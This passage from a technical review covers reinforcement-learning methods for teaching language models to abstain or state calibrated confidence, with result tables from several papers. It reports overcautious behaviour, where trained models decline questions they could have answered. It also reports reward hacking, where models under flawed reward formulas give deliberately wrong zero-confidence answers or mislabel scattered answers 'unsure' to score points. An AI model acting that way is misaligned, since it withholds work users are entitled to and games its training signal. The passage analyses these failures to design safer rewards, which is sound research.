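| Two-way reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Three-way reward (TruthRL) | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

The two-way reward almost eliminated abstention. It produced the most right answers, but also more wrong ones than the prompt alone. Only the three-way reward left either model with more right answers than wrong ones. Compared with the two-way reward, it lowered Llama's share of right answers by 5.7 points and its share of wrong answers by 42.8 points, which is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least 0.13 times as much harm as a right one does good. Qwen's share of right answers was 10 points lower than with the two-way reward, and about a fifth lower than before training.

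Llama abstained about as often after R-Tuning as after TruthRL, so caution can't explain the 11-point gap in correct answers. Some of the gap comes from supervised training, since ordinary fine-tuning also lowered accuracy. The R-Tuning labels also matched the scoring poorly. Wei and colleagues labeled a question unknown only if all 256 sampled answers were wrong, which set the accuracy threshold for answering at about 0.3% rather than 50%. A stricter labeling rule might have made R-Tuning more competitive.

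With retrieved documents, Llama's wrong answers fell from 54.1% to 18.8%, and its right answers rose from 37.7% to 44.4%. Qwen's wrong answers fell from 46.5% to 14.6%, and its right answers fell by one percentage point. The weakest result was on MuSiQue without retrieval, where the trained Llama model answered 8.2% of questions correctly and 16.0% incorrectly. It would have earned a higher reward by declining every question.

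To see which questions TruthRL declines, Wei and colleagues tested it on the CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, even with retrieval. It declined 84.5% of them and answered the other 15.5% wrongly, while the models trained by ordinary fine-tuning or with the two-way reward were wrong nearly every time. Across all of CRAG, TruthRL declined about 55% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, so it abstains much more readily on hard questions, as it should. The test on hard questions doesn't measure over-abstention, because it leaves out the questions that the original model could answer.

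Some of the improvement comes from more right answers rather than more abstention. On CRAG questions that ask the model to compare two named things, which models tend to guess at, wrong answers fell from 39.8% to 16.5% while abstentions rose only from 10.7% to 14.6%, so most of the drop came from new right answers.

Wei and colleagues used the same 256-sample labels to test whether it helps to mark the questions the model doesn't know. On questions labeled unknown, their variant gave +1 for abstaining and −1 for any answer. Adding the labels to the two-way reward cut Llama's wrong answers with retrieval from 47.7% to 38.3%. Adding them to the three-way reward left wrong answers at about 19% and lowered right answers by two points. Wei and colleagues suggest that the labels go out of date as the model learns. Old labels add little because the group of attempts already shows how often the current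 model is right.

Collecting new answers during training also seems to matter for preference training. With retrieval, Llama answered 51.1% of questions wrong after DPO on a fixed set of answers. Repeating DPO on newly collected answers lowered this to 31.7% after three rounds, but it rose to 42.8% after a fourth. Even the lowest rate was well above TruthRL's 18.8%. However, the DPO pairs depended on the 256-sample labels, so they included few examples that preferred abstention to a wrong answer on questions the model only occasionally got right.

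A poor grader can undo these effects. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model grader with simple rules during training, the model answered only 3.6% of questions, all incorrectly, and declined the rest. They attribute this to the rules' inability to recognize partly correct answers and subtle errors. Under a three-way reward, a grader that rejects correct answers because of their wording makes answering seem riskier than it is, which can train a model to abstain instead.

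### How much should an abstention earn?

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, kept +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones and varied the reward for abstaining. An abstention reward of r sets the threshold at (1 + r)/2. They trained Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen3 4B on about 8,000 questions from MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" as a fifth option. The table gives right, wrong and declined answers as percentages:

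| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite 2B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 45 / 49 / 7 | 65 / 27 / 7 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

Jha and colleagues conclude that moderate abstention rewards reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy. This holds for Qwen when compared with the model before it had an "I don't know" option, which was wrong 32.5% of the time. Compared with the untrained model with that option, only the highest reward reduced wrong answers, and it reduced right answers by the same amount, 17 percentage points. The test set had only about 100 questions, so an individual percentage could easily be off by nine points, and the direction of the trend is more reliable than any single result.

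Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, varied the penalty instead. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, trains with the scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose for benchmarks, in which a wrong answer loses λ points. They trained a separate model for each penalty, using Qwen3.5 4B for competition problems from the MATH dataset and the smaller Qwen3 1.7B for MedMCQA. Again the figures are percentages of right, wrong and declined answers:

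| Penalty λ | Threshold | MATH, 4B model | MedMCQA, 1.7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.5 / 11.4 / 0.1 | 50.1 / 49.9 / 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 87.6 / 6.3 / 6.1 | 31.9 / 21.9 / 46.2 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 85.8 / 6.1 / 8.2 | 15.9 / 5.2 / 78.9 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 81.8 / 5.2 / 13.0 | 6.3 / 0.9 / 92.8 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 62.9 / 2.8 / 34.4 | declines 99.6% |

In both sets of experiments, raising the threshold produced more abstentions and fewer wrong answers. On MATH, a penalty of 1 nearly halved the wrong answers and reduced right answers by less than one point, but on MedMCQA the same penalty reduced right answers by 18 points. The MATH model solved most problems reliably, so its chances of being right were usually far above the 50% threshold. The medical model was right about half the time, so many of its questions fell near or below the threshold.

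Raising the penalty also loses more right answers. On MATH, going from a penalty of 5 to 10 removed 2.5 points of wrong answers and 19 points of right ones, or nearly eight right answers for each error avoided. That trade makes sense if an error is as bad as losing ten right answers, but not if it is only as bad as losing two. Developers who want a cautious model should therefore base the penalty on the harm errors would do, then check whether the model is good enough to answer anything useful at that penalty.

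Abstaining from every question can be the correct response to the reward. The medical models never got more than 87% of their attempted answers right, so a threshold of 91% left them little to answer. Granite's collapse at a threshold of 65% has a similar explanation, although Granite may have abstained more than necessary. At a threshold of 50%, it was right on 15 of the roughly 21 questions it still answered, or 71%, which is above the 65% threshold.

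A collapse during training can be temporary. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained Qwen3 1.7B on logic puzzles about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth. With a penalty of 10, the model declined 97% of the easy puzzles after about 80 training steps, but only 10% by step 300. It kept declining over 95% of the hard ones. Presumably, it solved enough easy puzzles along the way to learn that answering them earned more reward than declining. With a penalty of 20, the model eventually declined every puzzle.

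TruthRL's results are consistent with this picture. On CRAG with retrieval, raising the abstention reward from −0.5 to 0 to 0.5 reduced wrong answers from 26.9% to 19.4% to 15.8%. Wei and colleagues prefer 0 because it gives the highest score for right answers minus wrong ones, but that score sets the same confidence threshold for answering as the reward of 0 does. If a user counts a right answer as one point gained and a wrong answer as three lost, the reward of 0.5 scores 3 points per 100 questions and the reward of 0 scores −2.

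In these experiments, abstention training removed fewer errors from larger models, which made fewer to begin with, but it also better preserved their correct answers. On the same test, TruthRL cut wrong answers from 45.1% to 21.5% for a 3B Llama model and from 27.1% to 18.2% for a 32B Qwen model. The share of correct answers rose by two points for the 32B model and fell by seven for a 3B Qwen model.

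### What do the cautious models decline?

Higher accuracy on attempted questions doesn't prove that a model declined the questions it should have. To check this, Mohamadi and colleagues gave each model's declined questions to the model trained with no penalty, which almost always answers. That model solved 88.5% of all MATH problems, but only 33.6% of those the penalty-1 model declined and 75.2% of those the penalty-10 model declined.

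Both models chose roughly the right problems to skip, because a problem with a 75% chance of success is worth skipping when the threshold for answering is 91%. But a closely related model could solve most of the problems that the penalty-10 model declined. On MedMCQA, abstention separated hard questions from easy ones less clearly. The penalty-free model correctly answered 37.6% of the questions that the penalty-1 model declined, compared with 50.1% of all questions.

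On reasoning problems, models often seem to abstain because the solution is taking too long. Mohamadi and colleagues read 44 abstentions on the logic puzzles and found that the stated reason was time or effort in 59% of them and that the puzzle was too hard in 23%. In one case, the penalty-10 model followed the same reasoning that had led the penalty-free model to the solution, but stopped one step short. The 4,096-token limit on response length may have encouraged models to give up early. Knowing whether to continue a calculation is a different skill from knowing whether one remembers a fact, so results on puzzles and mathematics are only indirect evidence about fabrication.

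Questions that one model declines can be passed to another. Mohamadi and colleagues gave each MATH problem to the penalty-10 model first, then to models with successively smaller penalties until one answered. This method got 90.0% of problems right and 10.0% wrong, with an average of 1.58 attempts per problem. Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts by the penalty-free model did slightly better, with 91.1% right and 8.9% wrong, but used about ten times as many attempts.

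Stating the penalty in the prompt would be much cheaper than training, but it rarely led models to abstain. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 models, all from 2025 or earlier, that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models almost never abstained on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, and never did on 1,273 medical questions. On GPQA's graduate-level science questions, however, GPT-4o's abstentions rose from 5% to 21%. Training a single model with randomly varied penalties also had a weak effect, so each level of caution needed its own model.

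An alternative to rewarding abstention is to train a model to state its confidence, then apply a cut-off. Mohamadi and colleagues trained such a model on MATH using Damani and colleagues' reward. With no penalty for errors, it matched the corresponding abstention model. With a penalty of 10, it answered 42.7% of questions correctly and 2.6% incorrectly, compared with 62.9% and 2.8% for the abstention model trained for that penalty. Its stated confidence was informative, but many correct answers fell below the 91% cut-off used for that penalty.

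### When the model never says "I don't know"

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that appears in the model's attempts. Jha and colleagues tested Granite on open-ended mathematics problems, which had no listed "I don't know" option. Even when instructed to abstain if uncertain, the model did so on only 0.03% of the problems. At that rate, with eight attempts per problem, only about one problem in 400 would have any attempt that abstained. After training with an abstention reward of −0.25, the model never abstained. Its wrong answers fell from 54% to 34%, but only because it solved more problems.

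They tried to fix this by starting with supervised examples in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". These examples get the model to produce the phrase so that reinforcement learning can reward or punish its use, though random labels can't teach the model what it knows. On the mathematics problems, the resulting model answered 35% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 39%. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, it gave 8 percentage points fewer wrong answers but also 31 points fewer right ones.

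Training on labels based on the model's own mistakes did worse still, with 21% of answers right and 34% wrong. Jha and colleagues attribute this to too many "I don't know" answers, which made up about 60% of the supervised answers, and say the model never recovered the lost accuracy. They suggest that 10% to 30% might work better.

### Using agreement between answers

The rewards described so far depend on a reference answer. An and Xu instead reward the model for expressing confidence that matches the agreement among its own answers. The model writes ten answers to a question, marking each "sure" or "unsure", and a second model groups together answers that imply each other. An answer in a group of five or more earns a point if marked "sure", and an answer in a smaller group earns a point if marked "unsure".

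When An and Xu rewarded only agreement between the model's stated confidence and the consistency of its answers, the model marked almost everything "unsure", because it could score full points by giving scattered answers with that label. They therefore added a reward for correct answers, and the method worked best when this reward had more weight than the confidence reward. The model still earns the confidence point for answering "sure" when it consistently makes the same mistake.

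An and Xu trained models on ParaRel. Their reliability score combines how well a model answers questions it knows with how well it declines those it doesn't (by marking its answer "unsure"), and a perfect score is 100. For Llama3 8B, R-Tuning scored higher than the agreement reward on ParaRel, 79.0 to 74.3. On TriviaQA, which neither model was trained on, R-Tuning scored only 49.5, while the agreement reward scored 70.8. Accuracy on TriviaQA was 68.4% before training, 26.3% after R-Tuning and 61.7% after training with the agreement reward.

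Some of that advantage comes from reinforcement learning in general. An and Xu also tested a reward based on one uncertainty score per question, which reached 65.0 on TriviaQA. Scoring each answer separately added about six points on TriviaQA and 12 on Natural Questions.

### Questions that nobody could answer

In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) apply the same algorithm to a different problem. Their unanswerable questions have a clear meaning but rest on a false premise or lack a necessary fact, such as a request to solve for y when y is never defined. The model should say "I don't know" and then explain what is missing.

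They started with Qwen2.5 3B and fine-tuned it on 4,600 worked examples written by DeepSeek-V3. Reinforcement learning followed, on a mixture of about 30% unanswerable and 70% answerable mathematics questions. Besides a point for correct formatting, the rewards were:

| Response | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", with the right explanation | −1 | 1 |
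| "I don't know", without it | −1 | 0.3 |

On an answerable question, abstaining scores worse than a wrong answer, so the reward encourages guessing however little the model knows. It trains the model to judge whether a question has an answer. If the model has a 50% chance of solving the question when it is answerable, and is certain to give a good explanation when it is not, abstaining has the higher expected reward once the chance that the question is unanswerable exceeds 60%. Without a good explanation, the threshold is 83%.

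In the developers' own test of about 2,900 questions, the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined rose from 9.4% to 68.1%, and the share for which it correctly explained the problem rose from 0.6% to 55.1%. Accuracy on answerable questions rose from 48.8% to 57.2%, and needless abstentions rose from 18.8% to 20.4%. The low starting point exaggerates the gains on unanswerable questions, because with five examples in the prompt, the untrained model declined 59.2% of them and correctly explained the problem for 44.4%.

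Liang and colleagues also removed parts of the training to see what each contributed. Without the supervised stage, the model still learned to decline 65.1% of unanswerable questions, but it gave the right explanation for only 8.5%. Before training, the model already declined some questions, though it gave correct explanations much less often. Reinforcement learning therefore had a tendency to decline that it could strengthen, unlike in Jha and colleagues' mathematics experiment.

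Without the penalty for needless abstention, the model declined more of the unanswerable questions (82.4%), but it also declined 36.2% of the answerable ones. A model trained with no unanswerable questions in reinforcement learning declined almost nothing and answered 67.5% of the answerable questions correctly. Liang and colleagues say their method preserves performance on answerable questions. That is true relative to the original model, but the model trained with their method was about 10 points less accurate on those questions than the one trained without unanswerable questions.

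## Can a model be trained to state confidence that matches its accuracy?

A model can be trained to state confidence that matches its accuracy, at least on questions like those in its training data. A 7-billion-parameter model trained both to answer and to state its confidence had an expected calibration error of 0.03. The same model trained only to answer correctly had an error of 0.37 and was just one percentage point more accurate. The trained models are better at matching confidence to accuracy on average than at giving their right answers more confidence than their wrong ones. Some plausible reward designs have also taught models to give up on questions they could have answered.

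### Supervised training on the model's own record

In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to state its confidence as part of its text. They generated about 100 types of addition and subtraction question, varying the number of digits and the wording, and measured how often GPT-3 got each type right. They then took 100 questions of each type, attached GPT-3's own answers, and fine-tuned the model to follow each answer with GPT-3's accuracy on that type. If GPT-3 solved 44% of one type, they labelled every answer of that type "44%", whether right or wrong.

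After training, GPT-3's stated confidence was well calibrated on these questions, but less so on other kinds of arithmetic. But the labels limit what the model can learn. As Lin and colleagues acknowledge, a correct answer to 10 × 10 could get a low-confidence label because GPT-3 fails at most two-digit multiplication. If a model reproduced the labels perfectly, its stated confidence would show which types of question it tends to get wrong, but not whether a particular answer was right.

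Grading each answer separately removes this limit. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, did this for six models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families, using about 20,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. They showed each model a question and the answer it had given, asked whether the answer was correct, and fine-tuned the model to choose "yes" or "no". The probability of "yes" is the confidence. Each label marks an answer only as right or wrong, so the model must learn from many examples what probability fits which kind of answer. The original model still writes the answers, and the tuned version supplies the confidence.

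Training on about 1,000 graded answers was enough to beat prompting and other simple methods, and adding more data helped less after about 5,000. A penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions reduced the expected calibration error from 0.299 to 0.108 on average, but AUROC rose only from 0.702 to 0.716. The penalty therefore mainly corrected the overall level of confidence and did little to improve the ranking of answers by confidence.

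Among the methods that required fewer resources, sampling ten answers and measuring their agreement gave good calibration but separated right answers from wrong ones poorly. Asking the model for a percentage separated them better, but the percentages were badly calibrated.

Kapoor and colleagues also tested whether people use a model's confidence scores. In a preliminary study, 181 participants took a multiple-choice exam with the help of Mistral 7B's answers and a confidence score for each. They tended to follow the model more when its confidence was high, but generally ignored scores drawn at random. The confidence scores mostly helped the weakest participants and had less effect on average accuracy.

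### One reward for the answer and the confidence

Both supervised methods leave the answers as they are. Reinforcement learning can improve the answers and the confidence together, and Damani and colleagues do this with a method they call RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons about the question, answers it, writes an analysis of what might be wrong, and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. With y = 1 for a right answer and y = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

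y − (q − y)²

The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error in the model's stated confidence, q. A right answer therefore scores 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one scores −q². At 90% confidence, these scores are 0.99 and −0.81. At 10%, they are 0.19 and −0.01.

A reward that combines two aims could end up trading one for the other. A model might, for example, prefer answers that are certain to be wrong, because their confidence is easy to get right. The expected reward rules this out. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected squared error is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), as for any Brier score. Subtracting this from the expected correctness, p, leaves

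p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

The model maximizes its expected reward by stating its confidence honestly (q = p), which gives an expected reward of p². This rises with p, so an answer that is more likely to be right always has a higher expected reward.

Compared with correctness-only reinforcement learning, though, RLCR rewards improvement less on questions the model rarely gets right and more on questions it usually gets right, because p² is nearly flat close to zero and steeper close to one. Raising the chance of success from 5% to 10% adds 0.0075 to the expected reward, while raising it from 85% to 90% adds 0.0875. Correctness-only reinforcement learning would add 0.05 in both cases.

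### When giving up pays better than trying

Small changes to the formula destroy this property. The simplest is to reward calibration alone. An honest model's expected reward is then −p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of zero when the answer is certainly right or certainly wrong, and a model can easily give an answer that is certainly wrong. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, it soon gave only empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and ended up with perfect calibration and zero accuracy.

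Adding a reward for correctness doesn't always solve the problem. The log score is another proper scoring rule, which gives ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. With 1 added for a right answer, an honest model can expect

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

This is negative whenever p is below about 0.65. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns exactly zero, so on any question below that level the model does better by not trying. Doubling the weight of the squared error in RLCR has a similar effect below 50%:

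| Chance of being right | Correctness only | RLCR | RLCR with doubled penalty | Correctness plus log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Damani and colleagues tested the log score on an artificial task where the model saw up to five draws and had to guess the next one from five options. The instructions allowed it to answer "−1" with zero confidence if it was very unsure. The model trained with the log score did this nearly every time and got nothing right, whereas the model trained with the RLCR reward reached 34.4% accuracy. This collapse did not occur on HotpotQA, where the model was given paragraphs to read and answered 59.5% of the questions correctly after training with the log score.

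Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, did find the problem on ordinary datasets, and call it confidence reward hacking. They trained Qwen2.5 3B with different rewards on four datasets. The clearest pattern came from a version of HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed at random, which makes some questions much harder. The table shows accuracy by difficulty:

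| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| RLCR with doubled penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The doubled penalty removed about a sixth of the right answers to easy questions and more than half of those to hard ones, as expected if the model gives up on questions it is unlikely to get right. The log score, which has a higher break-even point, removed more right answers at every level of difficulty. On DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, both rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero. RLCR itself stayed close to the accuracy of correctness-only training in both cases, although it was about two points lower on the hardest DeepMath problems.

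Some of the models that gave up answered "Unknown" with zero confidence, which is in effect abstention. Because this response scores zero on every question, it works like a reward for abstaining when confidence is below a threshold, which is 50% under the doubled penalty and about 65% under the log score. That might suit a developer who wants a cautious model, but stated confidence is supposed to let users choose their own threshold, and here the reward formula has already chosen it. Tan and colleagues add that developers could miss the problem if overall accuracy rises during training while the model gives up on some questions.

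Models don't always follow this incentive. On Big-Math, a broad collection of mathematics problems, accuracy on the hardest questions was 31.9% with the doubled penalty and 32.3% when only correctness was rewarded, even though the model's average chance of answering them correctly was well below 50%. Tan and colleagues don't establish when hacking occurs. The earlier HotpotQA experiment may have shown no collapse because Damani and colleagues trained the model on questions with paragraphs missing but tested it on questions with all the necessary paragraphs present. A model that had learned to give up only when evidence was missing would have looked normal on that test.

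### Which rewards are safe?

Tan and colleagues work out exactly which rewards avoid this incentive. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer given with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. Honest confidence is the best policy, and a better answer never pays less, if and only if

f′(c) ÷ (c − 1) = g′(c) ÷ c ≤ 0 for every c, and f ≥ g as c approaches zero

The equation makes the reward a proper scoring rule. The sign condition means that more confidence never lowers the reward for a right answer or raises it for a wrong one. The final inequality prevents reward hacking by ensuring that an honest model never lowers its expected reward by becoming more accurate. When such a model becomes slightly more likely to be right, its expected reward changes in proportion to f(c) − g(c), the reward for a right answer minus the reward for a wrong one at confidence c. This difference is smallest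 at the lowest confidence, so if it isn't negative there, it isn't negative anywhere.

RLCR barely passes this test, since right and wrong answers both earn zero at zero confidence. Doubling the penalty makes the reward fail, because a right answer at zero confidence then earns −1 while a wrong one earns 0. The log score also fails, because the reward for a right answer falls without limit as confidence approaches zero.

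A simple repair to the log score is to multiply it by 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, and keep the stated confidence between 1/203 and 202/203. Right and wrong answers then receive the same reward at the lower limit. Training with the scaled log score gave accuracy close to that of correctness-only training on all four datasets, including the hardest DeepMath problems, where accuracy was 42.6% with the scaled score and 41.9% with correctness-only training.

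A safe reward can still harm accuracy, because the conditions apply to the best policy, which training may not find. A hybrid of the squared error and the log score meets all the conditions, but training with it gave 33.1% accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems, compared with 53.1% for training on correctness only. Tan and colleagues describe accuracy under the safe rewards as largely similar to correctness-only training, which is true of most of their results but not this one.

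A safe reward can penalize overstating confidence more heavily than understating it while still making honesty the best policy. In theory, this makes no difference to a perfectly trained model, but real training is imperfect. Across most of the models and datasets in these experiments, rewards that penalized overstatement more heavily produced models that were less overconfident.

### How well does RLCR work?

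For their main experiments, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. They removed none, one or both of the two paragraphs needed for the answer, each in a third of the questions, to vary how much evidence the model had. They trained separate models on 15,000 problems from Big-Math. One baseline was a second 7B model, trained on graded answers to judge whether the first model was right.

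| Test and training | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HotpotQA** | | | | |
| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Correctness only, with a second model as judge | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| **Mathematics** | | | | |
| None | 56.1% | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
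| Correctness only, with a second model as judge | 72.9% | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| RLCR | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| RLCR after supervised examples | 72.2% | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

After training that rewarded only correct answers, the model stated 90% to 100% confidence in nearly every HotpotQA answer, right or wrong. The model trained with RLCR used a much wider range of confidence levels, and its accuracy at each level was close to the stated confidence.

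Most of RLCR's improvement in Brier score, from 0.37 with correctness-only training to 0.21, came from lowering confidence to the right average level. A model with 62.1% accuracy that attached "62%" to every answer would score about 0.235. A much smaller part of the improvement came from telling right answers and wrong ones apart, so the drop in ECE overstates the advance in self-knowledge.

The second model did about as well as RLCR on HotpotQA and ranked answers better in mathematics. RLCR caught up in mathematics only when its training began with 500 worked solutions to which DeepSeek-R1 had added an analysis of possible errors, and that version lost accuracy on other subjects. RLCR's main advantage on familiar questions is therefore that it needs only one model.

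The correctness-trained model's word probabilities also carried more information about whether its answers were right than its stated confidence did. The average probability it assigned to the words of its HotpotQA answers had an AUROC of 0.72, higher than that of RLCR's stated confidence, but was poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.36. Rescaling those probabilities on a small set of graded answers, as Kapoor and colleagues do with theirs, would preserve the ranking and might correct much of the calibration error, but the comparison doesn't include this method.

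Training a model to abstain produced less reliable confidence scores than training it to state confidence directly. Damani and colleagues rewarded a model with 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. After training, they told it never to abstain and asked for its confidence. Its accuracy was 62.1%, the same as with RLCR, but its ECE was 0.31 and its AUROC was 0.61. A reward for abstaining trains the model only to judge whether its chance of being right is above or below one threshold.

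Results with other models were more mixed. On HotpotQA, OLMo-2 7B had an ECE of 0.38 after correctness-only training and 0.09 after RLCR. The reduction was smaller for the newer Qwen3 8B, from 0.36 to 0.23. AUROC was 0.58 for both models, little better than chance. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point for both.

### The reward matters more than the written analysis

RLCR differs from correctness-only training in its reward, and also in having the model write about its doubts before stating a confidence. To separate the two, Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis and told the correctness-trained model to write one. On HotpotQA, this gave:

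| Training | Written analysis | Accuracy | Average length in tokens | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | yes | 62.1% | 249 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| RLCR | no | 61.7% | 113 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Correctness only | yes | 62.3% | 224 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Correctness only | no | 63.0% | 92 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

The reward accounts for most of the improvement. Without the analysis, the RLCR model kept most of its calibration advantage, and its responses were less than half as long. The analysis on its own barely helped the correctness-trained model. Writing analyses during training may still have helped the RLCR model learn, since the experiment removed them only at test time.

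The analysis probably adds little that a capable classifier couldn't find in the solution itself. Damani and colleagues trained separate classifiers to predict whether answers were right, some on RLCR responses with the stated confidence removed and others on responses from a model trained for correctness, which contained no analysis. The analyses helped classifiers of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, but at 7 billion parameters the difference disappeared.

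The confidence figures were also fairly consistent. When the model gave several different answers to the same HotpotQA question, its average confidences in them added up to about 100%, as they should when only one can be right. Repeated analyses of a single answer usually produced similar figures, so averaging them improved calibration only modestly.

### One number for every threshold

If users differ in how much certainty they need, one approach is to give the model a confidence threshold and train it to apply that threshold. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this at ByteDance with Qwen3 4B in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. For each training problem, they drew a random threshold t between 0 and 1 and put it in the prompt, along with the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose, in which the penalty for a wrong answer rises with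 t.

Wu and colleagues at ByteDance used reinforcement learning with random thresholds to teach a model when to decline to answer, but it didn't work. On problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the model declined about as often whatever threshold t it was given. It declined too often at t = 0, where a wrong answer isn't penalized, and still gave wrong answers at t = 1. Wu and colleagues blame the noisy training signal that random thresholds create. Mohamadi and colleagues also had little success with randomly varied penalties. The idea may still be workable, because Cheng and colleagues used supervised training to get a model to follow a stated level of caution. They had an example of the desired response for every question and level, whereas a model in reinforcement learning has to discover by trial and error how the threshold affects the reward. The ByteDance experiment also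 ran for only 60 training steps.

Wu and colleagues then removed the threshold from the prompt. The model always answers and states a confidence q, and a rule outside the model shows the answer if q is at least the threshold t and an abstention otherwise. For each threshold, they use a rescaled reward of 1 for a right answer, 2t − 1 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering is still worthwhile exactly when the chance of being right exceeds t. They average this reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1.

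For a right answer, thresholds up to q each contribute 1, and those above q contribute 2t − 1. The sum is

q + (q − q²) = 2q − q² = 1 − (1 − q)²

For a wrong answer, thresholds up to q each contribute −1, which gives

−q + (q − q²) = −q²

These are exactly the RLCR rewards. The squared error follows from scoring the model's confidence for users spread evenly across all thresholds.

The derivation also explains why the reward resists hacking. For a user with any threshold, a higher chance of being right either helps or, if the model would abstain anyway, makes no difference. The same is therefore true of an average over users. Tan and colleagues prove that this holds for any weighting of the thresholds, and that every safe reward is such an average, apart from constants added to the rewards for right and wrong answers. A developer can therefore design a reward by deciding which users matter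 most. Wu and colleagues gave extra weight to thresholds near 0 (for users who want every guess) and near 1 (for users who can't tolerate errors), which produced a version of the log score with limits on the stated confidence.

They trained Qwen3 4B on competition mathematics and tested it on AIME 2024 and on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 harder problems. ECE here is a smoothed version without bins:

| Training | BeyondAIME: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | AIME 2024: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
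|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.1% | 0.72 | 0.63 | 59.0% | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| Correctness only | 36.1% | 0.79 | 0.56 | 70.5% | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| All thresholds equal | 39.5% | 0.90 | 0.18 | 75.5% | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| More weight near 0 and 1 | 36.4% | 0.85 | 0.17 | 70.1% | 0.89 | 0.08 |
| Critic's estimate | 38.7% | 0.88 | 0.06 | 70.2% | 0.91 | 0.07 |

Training improved both how well confidence ranked answers and the average level of confidence, without reducing accuracy. The AUROC of 0.90 on BeyondAIME is far above the 0.69 that RLCR reached on HotpotQA with essentially the same reward. Part of the difference is that Qwen3 4B already separated its right and wrong answers fairly well before training.

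The method in the last row needs no reward for confidence. Some reinforcement learning algorithms, including the one used here, train a second network, the critic, to predict the reward that a response will earn. When the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, this prediction estimates the probability that the answer is right. The critic's predictions had the best calibration on BeyondAIME but did less well on factual questions. The critic needs no extra training, but its predictions don't appear in the model's text, so a developer would have to keep running it and show users its output.

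Wu and colleagues emphasize that their small model achieved a larger reduction in errors than GPT-5, a much larger model from 2025. To measure this, they divide the ratio of right to wrong answers shown to users, averaged over thresholds, by the ratio when the model answers everything. The ratio improved by a factor of 2.2 for the small model (third row) and 1.2 for GPT-5. But GPT-5 answered 68% of the problems correctly to begin with, so the answers it gave were still more reliable after abstentions. It gave about 2.6 right answers for every wrong one, and the small model gave about 1.5.

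Good calibration also doesn't help a model choose between its own answers to the same question. If it gives two answers, one of them right, and states 50% confidence in each, it is perfectly calibrated but has no basis for choosing one. Wu and colleagues point out that calibration can come entirely from knowing which questions are hard.

### Adding confidence in the reasoning

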